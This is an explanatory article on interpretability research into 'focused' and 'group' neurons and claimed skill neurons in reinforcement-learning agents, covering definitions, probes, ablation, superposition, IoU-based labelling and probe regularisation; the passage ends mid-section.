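# Focused neurons, group neurons and the search for skill neurons in reinforcement-learning agents

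## Neurons, concepts and learned policies

A neural network is a chain of simple numerical functions. Training adjusts their parameters until the network does something useful, such as labelling pictures, continuing a text or moving a robot. To learn how a trained network works, researchers sometimes look at its smallest parts, the neurons, and ask what each one responds to. Neurons that seem to encode one recognisable thing by themselves are called focused neurons, and those that encode it only in combination are called group neurons. Both terms come from research on language models. By 2025 researchers were also using them in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a network learns to act by trial and error, alongside the bolder idea that some neurons in such a network encode skills.

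### Neurons and concepts

Papers use "neuron", "unit" and "feature" for slightly different things. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021) defines a neuron as a single dimension of the output of any network component. Each layer block in the base version of the language model BERT outputs 768 numbers, so it has 768 neurons.

Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) apply this definition to networks that choose actions in *Neuron-level Balance between Stability and Plasticity in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In a fully connected layer, each neuron is one output, which depends on a weighted sum of all the layer's inputs. A convolutional layer, usually the first stage for images, slides small filters across the picture. Each filter produces a grid of values, one per position, called a channel, and Lan and colleagues count the whole channel as one neuron.

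The activation of a neuron is its value on one particular input. For a fully connected neuron, that is the number it outputs. For a channel, Lan and colleagues average the values over the grid, which records how strongly the filter's pattern is present in the picture but loses most of the information about where. This loss matters in a video game, where the position of the ball may be the main thing to know. Since an agent acts over time, Lan and colleagues write a(N, t) for the activation of neuron N at step t.

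The networks are small. For robot tasks, Lan and colleagues use three hidden layers of 768 neurons each, or 2,304 hidden neurons per network. For Atari games, they use three convolutional layers with 32, 64 and 64 channels, followed by two hidden layers of 768 neurons each, for a total of 1,696 channels and neurons.

A concept is something people bring to the network. Sajjad and colleagues describe it as a coherent fragment of knowledge. For text, they use a loose working definition: a group of words that share a linguistic property, such as words ending in "ed" or names of cities. A concept can be written as a function that returns 1 if the input has the property and 0 if it does not. For an image, the property might be "contains a tree", one of the examples that *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) takes from work on image networks. For a state of the game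 Pong, in which the agent controls the right-hand paddle, it might be "the ball is in the right half of the screen".

Yes-or-no concepts slightly oversimplify control problems. The distance between a robot's gripper and a handle, for example, is continuous, so defining the concept "the gripper is at the handle" requires a threshold, say 3 cm. A neuron whose activation rises smoothly as the gripper approaches will then appear to detect "closer than 3 cm", although its activation does not change abruptly at 3 cm.

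### Learning to open a drawer

*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes a basic loop in which an agent picks an action, its environment changes in response, and the agent picks its next action based on that change. For example, the agent might control a robot arm that has to open a drawer. *Meta-World* (Yu, Quillen and colleagues, 2019) included this task in a benchmark of 50 manipulation problems for a simulated arm, and Lan and colleagues later used it in their search for skill neurons.

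The state is the situation the agent has to act in. The drawer agent receives it as 39 numbers. Eighteen describe the present moment: the position of the gripper (three numbers), how far it is open (one), and the position and orientation of up to two objects (seven each). Another eighteen give the same measurements from the previous time step, and the last three give the position of the goal. If a task has no second object, the simulator sets its seven numbers to zero. Atari agents receive pixels instead.

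An action consists of four numbers between −1 and 1. Three move the gripper in space and one sets the force in its fingers. The policy, usually written π(a|s), gives the probability of choosing action a in state s. In deep reinforcement learning the policy is a neural network, and its neurons are the ones that can affect what the arm does.

After every step the agent receives a reward, a single number. For the drawer task it is

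reward = 5 × (closeness of the handle to its target + closeness of the gripper to the handle),

where each closeness term is 1 inside a small tolerance and falls off smoothly outside it. The maximum is therefore 10. (The benchmark has had two sets of rewards. McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-World+*, found that this one had at some point overwritten an older set, in which success at picking up and placing an object earned around 1,200 per step, so results from different papers may not be comparable.)

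An episode is one attempt, from a fresh starting position to a stopping point. Yu and colleagues ran each episode for 500 steps. The drawer's position varies between episodes, so the agent cannot rely on one memorised movement and has to use the state.

The return is the sum of the rewards from a given step onwards, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ is 0.99 in most of the experiments of Yu and colleagues, so a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its value. The agent is trained to find a policy that maximizes expected return. An arm that earned the maximum reward of 10 at each of the 500 steps would have a return of about 993.

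The formula can give similar rewards to an arm that fails and one that succeeds. An arm that grips the handle but never pulls collects a little over 5 per step, while an arm that opens the drawer and then moves away still collects at least 5. Yu and colleagues note that reward values do not directly indicate success, and they define success separately, for most tasks as an object lying within a small distance of its goal. For the drawer, that distance is 0.03, or 3 cm. A neuron that follows the reward therefore does not necessarily follow success.

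### Actor and critic

The policy network can be updated at the end of each episode using the total reward, but a total over hundreds of steps is a noisy measure of which actions were good. Many algorithms therefore also train a second network, called the critic, to estimate future return. The policy network is then called the actor. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives noise reduction as a main reason for adding a critic.

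In the version that matters most for the drawer example, soft actor-critic, the critic computes Q(s, a), the return to expect after taking action a in state s and following the current policy from then on. Training alternates between two adjustments:

1. The critic's estimate for the current step moves towards the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. In this way information about a drawer that opens late in the episode works its way back to earlier steps.
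2. The actor shifts towards actions to which the critic assigns a high Q. The algorithm adds a bonus for keeping some randomness, so that the agent goes on trying alternatives.

When the gripper has just closed on the handle, pulling and drifting sideways earn almost the same immediate reward. But pulling leads to many steps that each earn a reward of nearly 10, and once the critic's estimates reflect this, the actor's training makes pulling more likely.

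The critic is normally not used after training. As Yang, Mishani and colleagues (2025) point out in *Parallel Heuristic Search as Inference for Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning Models*, standard deployment uses only the actor to select actions. *Improving cosmological reach of a gravitational wave observatory using Deep Loop Shaping* (2025) describes a controller whose policy has to run in real time on measurements from the actual plant. Because the critic is used only in training, it can be much larger and can in principle use information that the real plant would never supply.

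If the actor and critic are separate networks, a search for skill neurons may therefore find a critic neuron that is active exactly when the drawer slides open but plays no part in opening it. Deleting that neuron from the trained agent would not change its movements. It may still have mattered a good deal during training, when the critic's estimates shaped what the actor learned.

The critic can also affect behaviour at run time, as in Yang and colleagues' search method, where the actor proposes actions and the critic ranks them while the robot is planning. Some agents don't cleanly separate the actor from the critic. In the agent of *Analyzing the Hidden Activations of Deep Policy Networks* (2021), the two share one network with two output heads, so a neuron in the shared part contributes to both the choice of action and the estimate of return.

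### Is there a drawer-opening unit?

In a network trained on photographs, a face-detecting unit would have high activation when the picture contains a face and low activation when it does not. Does a trained agent have any single unit whose activation tracks opening a drawer in the same way?

Comparing a neuron for a face with one for opening a drawer is not straightforward, because a face is already in the picture, while the agent has to open the drawer over many steps. *Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations* (2025) splits the task into grabbing the handle, pulling the drawer to the target point and holding it there, with a separate threshold on the state for each. A candidate unit could therefore be related to the task in several ways. Its activation might correlate with a fact about the state, such as the gripper being at the handle. It might cause a movement,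 such as the arm pulling. Or its activation might be higher when the agent succeeds than when it fails.

Lan and colleagues report a neuron of the last sort. After training an agent on the drawer task, they plotted the neuron's activations separately for success and failure, and found that high activations went with success. They concluded that the neuron encodes a critical skill, and they call neurons they select for this kind of agreement "RL skill neurons". The correlation may well be solid, but a neuron that only registered an open drawer would produce the same plot. The benchmark defines success by the handle's position, which is among the 39 numbers the agent receives.

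Researchers have a few standard tools for telling such cases apart:

- **Probe:** a small classifier that researchers train on a network's activations to predict a concept. Good predictions mean that the information is present in the activations, though Lee and colleagues warn that the network itself may make no use of it.
- **Ablation:** setting a neuron to zero, or to some other constant, to see what the network loses.
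- **Stimulation:** forcing a neuron to a chosen active value to see what the network then does.
- **Matched random control:** the same intervention on equally many randomly chosen neurons. Damage to almost any part of a network may hurt performance somewhat, so the chosen neurons have to matter more than a random handful.

For the drawer agent, a convincing case would probably need several of these at once. The analogy with the face unit would begin to look fair if forcing one neuron high made the arm grip and pull wherever the drawer stood, while forcing random neurons high did not. Even then, the neuron might only trigger a skill that the rest of the network carries out.

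The answer matters first to people who want to inspect an agent. Lee and colleagues argue that knowing which concepts a network uses shows its users what information an output is based on, and helps with debugging. For instance, an agent might have learned to treat "the gripper has moved back" as a sign that the drawer is open. It would do well until the gripper slipped off the handle. A readable unit could expose the mistake before then, provided its label correctly describes what it encodes.

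Sajjad and colleagues list controlling a system's behaviour and removing less useful neurons among the possible benefits of neuron analysis. A readable neuron is useful for editing behaviour only if changing it affects the intended behaviour and little else. If one neuron in the actor were responsible for pulling, an engineer could suppress pulling by holding that neuron at zero. If pulling depends on hundreds of neurons that are also used for reaching and gripping, the same edit will either do nothing or harm much more than pulling.

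Lan and colleagues came to the subject because an agent that learns a second task tends to lose the first. When they trained an agent in turn on pressing a button and opening a window, without protecting what it had already learned, their measure of forgetting, the average drop in success on earlier tasks, was 0.99, where 1 would be a complete loss. To reduce this forgetting, they find the neurons that matter for the old task and shrink the updates to those neurons while the agent learns the new one, and they also rehearse some old experience. Protecting old tasks in this way is a good reason to rank neurons by importance, but it does not strictly require any of them to encode a skill, because a neuron that only detects the handle would be worth protecting too.

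## What focused and group neurons are

At the start of their survey, Sajjad and colleagues define "focused neurons" as individual neurons that learn a single concept and "group neurons" as a set of neurons that represent a concept in combination. Lan and colleagues adopted both terms in an appendix to their reinforcement-learning paper, with slightly different wording. They say that a focused neuron encapsulates a single concept and that group neurons represent one collectively. Neither definition includes a rule for deciding whether a particular neuron qualifies.

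Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018) drew this distinction a little earlier, in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, a study of networks that translate or predict text. They supposed that such networks contain both "individual focused neurons" and groups of "distributed neurons", depending on the property. They asked how localised each linguistic property is and, separately, whether some neurons are exclusive to some properties. The later definition combines both questions in the phrase "a single concept", which makes it easy to mistake an answer to one for an answer to the other.

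### Two readings of "a single concept"

Suppose a table has a row for every neuron and a column for every concept, with a tick wherever the neuron's activation gives some information about whether the concept is present. A neuron is exclusive if its row has only one tick, so that it responds to that concept and nothing else. A concept has a sole carrier if its column has only one tick, so that no other neuron carries it.

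"Learns a single concept" most naturally means exclusivity. But anyone who hopes to remove a behaviour by deleting one neuron needs sole carriage as well, because a second neuron with the same tick could keep the behaviour going. The two properties can occur in any combination:

| | No other neuron carries the concept | Other neurons carry it too |
|---|---|---|
| **The neuron responds to nothing else** (monosemantic) | Strict local code; grandmother cell in the popular sense | Local code with spares; grandmother cell in the looser sense |
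| **The neuron responds to other concepts too** (polysemantic) | One neuron shared by several concepts | Distributed code |

Theorists sometimes assume a strict local code because it is easy to reason about. *Using Single-Neuron Representations for Hierarchical Concepts as Abstractions of Multi-Neuron Representations* (2024), for instance, gives every basic concept one designated neuron. In the drawer agent, this would mean that one neuron is active exactly when the gripper is at the handle, and the activations of all the others carry no information about whether it is there. This condition is hard to meet because the gripper's position is among the agent's inputs, and any neuron that depends on it will carry some information about whether the gripper has arrived.

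The best-known example of a local code with redundant cells comes from the human brain, where researchers found single cells that respond to pictures of a particular celebrity, such as Jennifer Aniston. *The unreasonable effectiveness of small neural ensembles in high-dimensional brain* (2018) argues that there must be many Jennifer Aniston cells, because electrodes reach only a tiny fraction of the brain's cells and would almost certainly have missed a single one. The same article describes these cells as responding to a small group of related concepts, so they are only approximately exclusive to one person.

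In a network that is too small for its job, one might expect a neuron to be the only one that carries a particular fact while also carrying others. For example, one neuron might be active when the gripper is at the handle and also when the fingers are fully open, with no other neuron carrying either fact. Deleting that neuron would lose both. Binary numbering is a simple example of a distributed code. Three neurons can label eight objects from 000 to 111. Each neuron is on for four of the eight objects, and all three are needed to identify the object. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace the study of distributed representations in neural networks back to work by Geoffrey Hinton and others in 1986.

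"Grandmother cell" is a neuroscientists' term, and people use it in both senses shown in the table. The popular picture is of one cell for one grandmother. Knauer and Rodner (2026), in *In Search of Grandmother Cells*, ask only for exclusivity: a neuron that responds to a single concept and no other. They looked for such neurons in TabPFN, a network that makes predictions from tables of data, in this case the records of emergency-department patients. Their concepts were diagnostic codes. For each neuron and each code they computed a "surprisal", which is high if few neurons in the network have an equally strong statistical link to that code. They then took

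selectivity = surprisal for this concept ÷ sum of the neuron's surprisals for all concepts,

so a perfect grandmother cell would score 1. The highest value they found was 0.73, for a neuron linked to congenital malformations, and they concluded that they had not found a grandmother cell. In another of their tasks, one neuron had the strongest link to transport accidents of all 2,304 neurons in the network, but a selectivity of only 0.30. That result was not statistically significant, but it illustrates the point well enough: the best neuron for a concept may have a good deal else to do.

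### Three kinds of group

The phrase "in combination" is as ambiguous as "a single concept". Neurons can share a concept in at least three ways, and altering the network has quite different effects in each case.

In the simplest case, the members of a group are redundant copies. For example, two neurons may both have high activations when the gripper reaches the handle. It is a stretch to say that they represent the concept in combination, since either one would be enough.

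Another possibility is pooled evidence, where every member is a poor guide and the average is a good one. Suppose that each neuron's activation is +1 when the concept is present and −1 when it is absent, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 2, independent from neuron to neuron. With one neuron, the best rule is to answer "present" whenever the activation is above zero. The rule fails when the noise pushes the activation across zero, which is half a standard deviation away, so it is right about 69% of the time. Averaging n neurons keeps the signal at ±1 and divides the noise by √n. The accuracy is then

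Φ(√n / 2),

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations. For 16 neurons this is Φ(2), or about 98%.

Assuming independent noise is optimistic, because neurons in one layer receive the same inputs and will often be wrong at the same time. If the noise in any two neurons has a correlation of 0.25, the average of 16 neurons is right about 82% of the time, and adding more neurons can't raise that above 84%. If the correlation is 1, the neurons are again copies of each other, and averaging them is no better than using one.

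The remaining possibility is a combination, in which the concept depends on how the neurons' activations relate to each other. The standard example is exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two things is true. Suppose one neuron is on when the gripper is in the left half of the workspace, and another is on when the handle is in the left half. The concept "gripper and handle are on opposite sides" is present exactly when one neuron is on and the other is off. If all four arrangements are equally common, guessing from either neuron alone is right 50% of the time, while using both is right every time. The concept's column in the table of ticks would therefore be empty, even though the layer has the information.

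| Group | One neuron alone | Whole group | After losing one neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two perfect copies | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Pooled evidence, 16 neurons with independent noise | 69% | 98% | 97% |
| Exclusive-or pair | 50% | 100% | 50% |

A search that compares each neuron's activation with the concept would find the copies but miss the exclusive-or pair. Ablating one neuron at a time would find the pair but miss the copies, because losing one copy changes nothing. In either search, a neuron that contributes a sixteenth of the pooled evidence would show only a weak effect.

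Researchers also use "group" for neurons that merely resemble each other. Sajjad and colleagues also list finding neurons that encode similar knowledge among the aims of neuron analysis, and some of the methods they review cluster neurons whose activations rise and fall together. In *NeurFlow* (2025), a method for analysing image networks, a group consists of neurons that capture similar visual features. Such clustering is good at finding neurons that duplicate each other, but it has no basis for grouping the two exclusive-or neurons in the example above, because their activations are uncorrelated.

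In *ConceptTracer*, Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner (2026) suggest a more principled way to sort groups by splitting the information that neurons hold about a concept into unique, redundant and synergistic parts. Copies would show up as redundant, and the exclusive-or pair as synergistic. They leave this for future work.

### Hard cases

In their survey, Sajjad and colleagues describe a neuron that other researchers found in a translation network. Its activation is positive for present-tense verbs and negative for past-tense verbs. Whether it encodes one concept or two depends on the list of concepts. If the list contains only "this verb is in the present tense", the neuron is focused, and a past-tense verb just means the concept is absent. If the list has separate entries for present-tense and past-tense verbs, the neuron responds to both. They mention it right after neurons that capture different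 senses of a word, in a passage on neurons with one meaning and with several. But present and past are related, so it seems more natural to call the neuron focused on tense, a concept with two opposite values.

Setting this neuron to zero therefore puts it halfway between its "past" and "present" states, not in its "past" state. An agent whose actions run from −1 to 1 might well contain similar neurons for moving left and right, and a value of zero there would also mean neither direction, rather than that the neuron is off.

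A harder case is a neuron that carries different concepts at different levels of activation. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, recorded neurons of a Llama language model on news articles of four classes: world, sports, business, and science and technology. For each class, a neuron's activations formed a roughly bell-shaped distribution. In the neurons they ranked highest for a class, the four distributions had different centres and overlapped only a little. They therefore assign each concept a range of the neuron's activation, centred on its mean for that concept and extending some multiple of the standard deviation to either side. In one neuron, activations on typical technology articles, such as those about microprocessors, lay in the middle of the technology range. Activations on articles about subscription plans, which overlap with business, lay near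 the upper edge, and the activation on an article about genetically altered "marathon racers" lay near the lower edge.

The ranges have some practical value. When Haider and colleagues tried to erase one concept by changing a neuron only within that concept's range, they damaged other concepts less than by masking the whole neuron, by up to 25 percentage points. "Focused" could reasonably describe each of the neuron's ranges, but it would be an odd word for the neuron as a whole.

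A neuron that activates strongly for technology and moderately for business may or may not count as polysemantic, depending on the definition. Barez and colleagues would not count it, because they require large activations for two distinct concepts and also require that interventions on those activations affect the model's behaviour for both.

Haider and colleagues count a neuron as polysemantic if it is among the top 30% for more than one concept. By this measure they find a lot of polysemanticity. In the language model GPT-2, the top neurons for positive and for negative film reviews overlap by more than 60%. I would not read much into that figure without a baseline, since the top 30% of two unrelated rankings would already overlap by about 30%. And because the ranking uses the size of the activation, a neuron that is strongly active for any film review will appear on both lists even if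 it does not distinguish positive reviews from negative ones.

The next case concerns the axes along which researchers measure activations. Think of a layer with two neurons as a plane, with one axis for each neuron. Neuron x is 1 when concept A is present and 0 otherwise, and neuron y does the same for concept B. Both are as focused as a neuron can be. Now turn the axes by 45 degrees, which gives two new neurons:

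u = (x + y) / √2 and v = (y − x) / √2.

| Present | x | y | u | v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only A | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| Only B | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |

If the four situations are equally common, u or v alone predicts whether A is present with at most 75% accuracy. Together they determine it exactly, because x = (u − v) / √2. The rotation has therefore turned two focused neurons into a group of two polysemantic neurons, without changing how much information the layer carries. If the next layer takes weighted sums, a change to its weights could undo the rotation and leave the network's outputs exactly the same.

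The idea of a focused neuron depends on a layer treating its individual axes in a special way, which many layers do. For example, networks often set each neuron's activation to zero if it is negative. This leaves x and y unchanged but changes the −0.71 in v to 0, so the turned layer no longer passes on the same values. Barez and colleagues say that such a layer has a privileged basis, meaning that its individual axes are significant in themselves. They say that the residual stream of a transformer, the running total to which each layer adds its output, has no privileged basis.

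This is awkward for the original definition, because Sajjad and colleagues illustrate what a neuron is with the 768 outputs of a BERT layer block, which are read from that running total. The definition suits reinforcement-learning agents better, because their hidden layers usually apply a function to each neuron separately, such as setting negative values to zero. Individual neurons in those layers are therefore at least sensible axes along which to look for focused neurons.

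Finally, the definition allows groups so large that the term is no longer useful. If a concept can be worked out from a layer's activations, the set of all neurons in that layer represents it "in combination" and so counts as a group. Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, dealt with this by looking for the smallest set of neurons that does nearly as well as the whole network. They trained a probe on all neurons, ranked the neurons by their weights in it, and retrained the probe on the top 1%, the top 2% and so on, until its accuracy came within half a percentage point of the original probe's.

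For labelling parts of speech, 400 of BERT's 9,984 neurons were enough, or 4%. For a more demanding task that labels each word's role in the syntax of its sentence, one of their other models needed 2,365 of its 7,168 neurons, or 33%. (These sets serve a whole labelling task with many concepts, so the set for any single concept may be smaller.)

The size of a group also depends heavily on what counts as "nearly as well". When Durrani and colleagues allowed a loss of two percentage points instead of half a point, the group shrank from 2,365 neurons to 716. In some cases, the choice of neurons hardly mattered. For the syntax task in BERT, keeping the best-ranked 20% of neurons and zeroing the rest gave an accuracy of 75%, while keeping a random 20% gave 71%. For parts of speech, the best-ranked 20% gave 90% and a random 20% gave 28%. Calling the best-ranked neurons a group is therefore informative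 for parts of speech but not very informative for syntax.

### Superposition

Polysemantic neurons seem to be common, and the usual explanation is superposition. A layer of 768 neurons can give at most 768 concepts a neuron of their own. If more concepts are useful, the network can store them as overlapping directions in activation space.

Two neurons are enough to show how this works. Place three concepts at equal angles in the plane:

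A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87).

Projecting the layer's activations onto a concept's direction gives a reading for that concept. When only A is present, the reading for A is 1 and the readings for B and C are −0.5, which the next layer can remove by setting negative values to zero. When A and B are both present, each reads 0.5, which is weaker but still usable. When all three are present, their directions add up to (0, 0), the same activations as when none is present. The scheme therefore stores three concepts in two neurons but produces errors when too many of them occur together, so it suits rare concepts. A layer with hundreds of neurons has room for far more nearly perpendicular directions, and the interference between any two of them can be small.

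Neither neuron in this example has a single meaning. The first is positive for A and negative for B and C, and the second is positive for B and negative for C. The concepts may be unrelated. They share neurons because there are fewer neurons than concepts.

Barez and colleagues stress that superposition is still a hypothesis in large language models, and that polysemantic neurons do not prove it. They cite work from 2024 in which polysemantic neurons arose even though there were enough neurons for all the concepts. The 45-degree turn is a simpler example, since it produces polysemantic neurons with only two concepts and two neurons.

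Estimates of how many meanings a neuron has differ considerably between models. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) had language models describe the texts that activate a neuron most strongly, then broke the descriptions into elementary parts and clustered them. In the layers they sampled, they found averages of 4.5 to 5.5 meanings per neuron in a Llama model, but only 2.2 to 2.5 in a Gemma and a Qwen model. These counts depend on how finely the clustering separates meanings. They also use only the strongest activations, so they would miss a concept that activates a neuron only moderately.

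It is less clear that small agents are short of neurons. The drawer agent receives 39 numbers and has 768 neurons in each hidden layer, more than enough to give each input its own neuron. But a policy may need many combinations of those inputs, and nobody has a list of them, so we can't rule out superposition by comparing the number of neurons with the number of inputs.

### What a usable definition needs

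The hard cases suggest that the original definitions need three additions: a list of concepts, a limit on the size of a group and a test. With these in place, one can say:

- A neuron is focused on a concept if it passes the test for that concept and fails it for every other concept on the list.
- A set of neurons is a group for a concept if it passes the test, is no larger than the limit, and contains no smaller set that passes.

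Under the last condition, a whole layer doesn't count as a group if part of it is enough. Redundant copies count as several focused neurons instead of a group, provided that each is exclusive. The exclusive-or pair is still a group. Neurons that pool evidence also still form a group, but not a unique one. In the example with 16 independent neurons, reaching a pass mark of 90% takes seven neurons, and any seven are enough, so there are 11,440 different groups for the same concept. A pass mark of 95% takes eleven. Someone who reports "the" group for a concept may therefore have found one of thousands. These definitions deliberately don't require sole carriage, which is a separate claim that requires checking all the other neurons.

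A neuron's selectivity depends partly on how many concepts are on the list. A neuron that is equally linked to every concept has a selectivity of about 0.04 on a list of 24 and about 0.003 on a list of 354. When Knauer and colleagues used broad and narrow diagnostic codes side by side, the neurons' scores fell into two separate clusters, higher for the broad codes and lower for the narrow ones, because there were fewer broad codes.

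A list can also be too short without any formula revealing it. Sajjad and colleagues mention a neuron that seemed to detect horse racing until researchers generated new sentences for it and found that it responded to racing in general. Some lists may lack the right concept because people have no word for it. Barez and colleagues allow for a network using such concepts, and a neuron that encodes one could seem to respond to unrelated things even though it has a single meaning.

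The main choice of test is between reading a neuron's activation and intervening on it. Knauer and Rodner measure how much a neuron's activation reveals about a concept. In their example of a neuron for the word "blue", Barez and colleagues want the activation to be high for that word and near zero otherwise, and they also want changing it to shift the output towards or away from blue-related concepts. Reading tests also differ in what they can detect. A test that applies a threshold to a weighted sum of activations can get at most three of the four exclusive-or cases right, so it would reject a pair of neurons that together represent an exclusive-or concept perfectly.

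Lan and colleagues' drawer neuron shows how much these choices matter. Their plot compares its activations on one concept, success. With only one concept, any neuron that responds to it has a selectivity of 1, so the plot can't show that the neuron is focused. A fairer list would also include "the gripper is at the handle", "the drawer is open" and "the arm is moving back".

But in a trained agent's ordinary episodes, these nearly always occur with success. Separating them from success would require staging situations that the agent rarely meets, such as a drawer that is already open while the gripper is still far away.

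## How a concept is assigned to one neuron or to several

To find which neurons in the drawer agent encode "the gripper is at the handle", a researcher could record every neuron's activation over a few thousand time steps, label each step by whether the concept is true, and look for neurons whose activations vary with the labels. Some methods test each neuron separately, so they can never return a group. Others fit all the neurons together, and the number they return depends partly on settings the researcher chose. The same network may therefore appear to encode the concept in one neuron or in forty.

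### Scoring one neuron at a time

The most direct method turns the neuron's activation into a yes or no as well, by counting the neuron as active whenever its activation is above some threshold. The overlap between neuron and concept is then their intersection over union, or IoU:

IoU = (inputs where the neuron is active and the concept is true) ÷ (inputs where at least one of the two holds).

If a neuron is active on 100 inputs, the concept is true of 80, and both hold for 60, then at least one holds for 100 + 80 − 60 = 120 inputs. The IoU is 60/120 = 0.5.

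*Network Dissection* (2017) introduced this kind of matching for image networks. It compares each channel, position by position, with image regions that people have labelled. Its threshold leaves each channel active at only 0.5% of positions. A longer version, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), counts a channel as a detector for a concept if the IoU is above 0.04. A channel can exceed 0.04 for several concepts, but the method keeps only the label with the highest score, so even a polysemantic detector gets a single label.

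*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that 0.04 is surprisingly low and unexplained. It is low partly because the activation threshold is strict. A concept that covers 5% of positions can't score above 0.1, because the channel is active over only a tenth of that area. An unrelated concept would on average score no more than 0.005, so 0.04 is at least eight times the chance level, though far from a close match. The same article points out that a match does not show whether the network uses the channel for the concept, and no choice of threshold can fix that.

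Average precision doesn't need a threshold on the activations. Sajjad and colleagues describe its use in language models, where each neuron's activations serve as predictions of the concept. One sorts the inputs from highest activation to lowest and, at each input that has the concept, computes the share of inputs so far that have it. Average precision is the mean of these shares. If the concept is present in the first, second and fourth of five inputs, the shares are 1, 1 and 3/4, and the average precision is 0.92. A neuron unrelated to the concept scores roughly the concept's frequency, so 0.92 is a high score for a rare concept but close to an unrelated neuron's score for a concept present in 90% of inputs.

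An even simpler score is the difference between a neuron's average activation when the concept is present and when it is absent. Antverg and Belinkov (2021) proposed this score, called Probeless, in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*.

None of these scores can identify a group, because each is computed from a single neuron. Even if two neurons were redundant copies and so ranked next to each other, the ranking would not show that they were copies.

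### Combining concepts into formulas

A neuron that matches no single concept well may still match a combination of concepts. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, searched for such combinations by joining concepts with AND, OR and NOT. They used 1,105 concepts to describe the 512 channels in the last convolutional layer of a network that recognises scenes. The best single label for channel 106 was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A formula of three concepts raised this to 0.12, and one of ten raised it to 0.17. The ten-concept formula includes bullrings, pitches, tennis courts and baseball fields but excludes football fields, so the channel seems to detect most kinds of sports field.

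A beam search builds the formulas. At each step, it extends the formulas it has kept by one concept, scores the results, and keeps the ten best. The mean IoU across channels rose from 0.059 for single concepts to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten concepts.

These formulas combine concepts, not neurons, so this search cannot find groups either. It can help show whether a neuron is focused, but only with some human judgement. The algorithm gives "bullring OR tennis court" and "bullring OR toaster" the same score if they overlap equally well with the activations, so Mu and Andreas had to read the formulas for a random sample of 128 channels. They judged that 69% described a meaningful combination and the other 31% included unrelated concepts.

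Beam search can also discard the first part of the best formula. For example, a channel might be active only on white cats. "White" and "cat" each cover a much larger area, so both have a low IoU, and the search might drop them in favor of ten narrower concepts before it can join them. Trying every formula takes a lot of computation. With 1,105 concepts and three ways to join them, there are about 12 billion formulas of up to three concepts. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, estimate that a full search in Mu and Andreas's setting would take 2.8 × 10¹⁴ operations.

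They avoid most of this work by estimating the highest score any extension of a partial formula could reach, and dropping the formula if that score is too low. They found that when concepts overlapped, 10–40% of the explanations from beam search were not the best available. The earlier *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) guarantees the best formula only among those the beam has kept. But it computes the IoU for a range of activations instead of only the highest ones, which suits neurons that carry different concepts at different activation levels.

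The formula with the highest IoU may still be a bad explanation. Suppose that a neuron is active on 900 of 1,000 inputs, and that an unrelated formula is true of 900. By chance, both hold for about 810 inputs and at least one holds for about 990, which gives an IoU of 0.82. Even if the two avoided each other as far as possible, they would have to coincide on 800 inputs, and the IoU would be 0.8. In general, for a neuron active on a share a of inputs and an unrelated formula true of a share c,

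expected IoU = ac / (a + c − ac).

An IoU is hard to interpret without knowing how often the neuron is active, because a formula that is true almost everywhere scores about as high as that rate. This baseline is negligible for image channels that are active at 0.5% of positions. It can be much higher in the other network Mu and Andreas studied, which judges whether one sentence follows from another, because there they counted a neuron as active whenever its activation was above zero. Three of the neurons they could interpret in this network had IoUs between 0.118 and 0.239, while neuron 473, which they labelled "unclear", had an IoU of 0.586. Its formula required a noun in the first sentence and the absence of "sleeping", "alone" and "nobody" from the second, which must be true of most sentence pairs. The high IoU may therefore show little more than that the neuron is active on somewhat over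 half of the pairs.

Negations make it easy to build a formula that is true almost everywhere, so long formulas are especially suspect. Researchers have used the same search on game-playing agents, where this problem also arises.

### Linear probes and the choice of penalty

A linear probe gives every neuron a weight, adds up the weighted activations, and predicts that the concept is present if the total is high enough. Researchers then rank the neurons by the size of their weights. Training usually includes a penalty on large weights, which strongly affects how the probe distributes weight among neurons that carry the same information.

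For example, suppose that two neurons always have the same activation x, and that the probe needs w₁x + w₂x to equal x. Any two weights that sum to 1 will do this, so the predictions give no reason to prefer one pair of weights over another. Only the penalty does:

| Weights | L1 penalty (sum of sizes) | L2 penalty (sum of squares) | Elastic net (both added) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
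| (0.7, 0.3) | 1 | 0.58 | 1.58 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The L1 penalty, also called the lasso, is the same for every split of the weight between the two neurons, so the training algorithm may return one neuron, both, or anything in between. The L2 penalty, also called ridge, is lowest for the even split. Elastic net is a weighted sum of the two penalties, so it is also lowest for the even split.

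Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, proved the general version of this for linear regression. With ridge or elastic net, identical inputs always get identical weights, while the lasso allows any split. Yes-or-no probes behave the same way, because there too only the sum of the two weights affects the predictions. For inputs that are merely similar, Zou and Hastie showed that elastic net keeps the difference between the weights below a bound proportional to

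√(2(1 − ρ)) / λ₂,

where ρ is the correlation between the inputs and λ₂ is the strength of the L2 part. The bound for a correlation of 0.98 is a fifth of the bound for 0.5.

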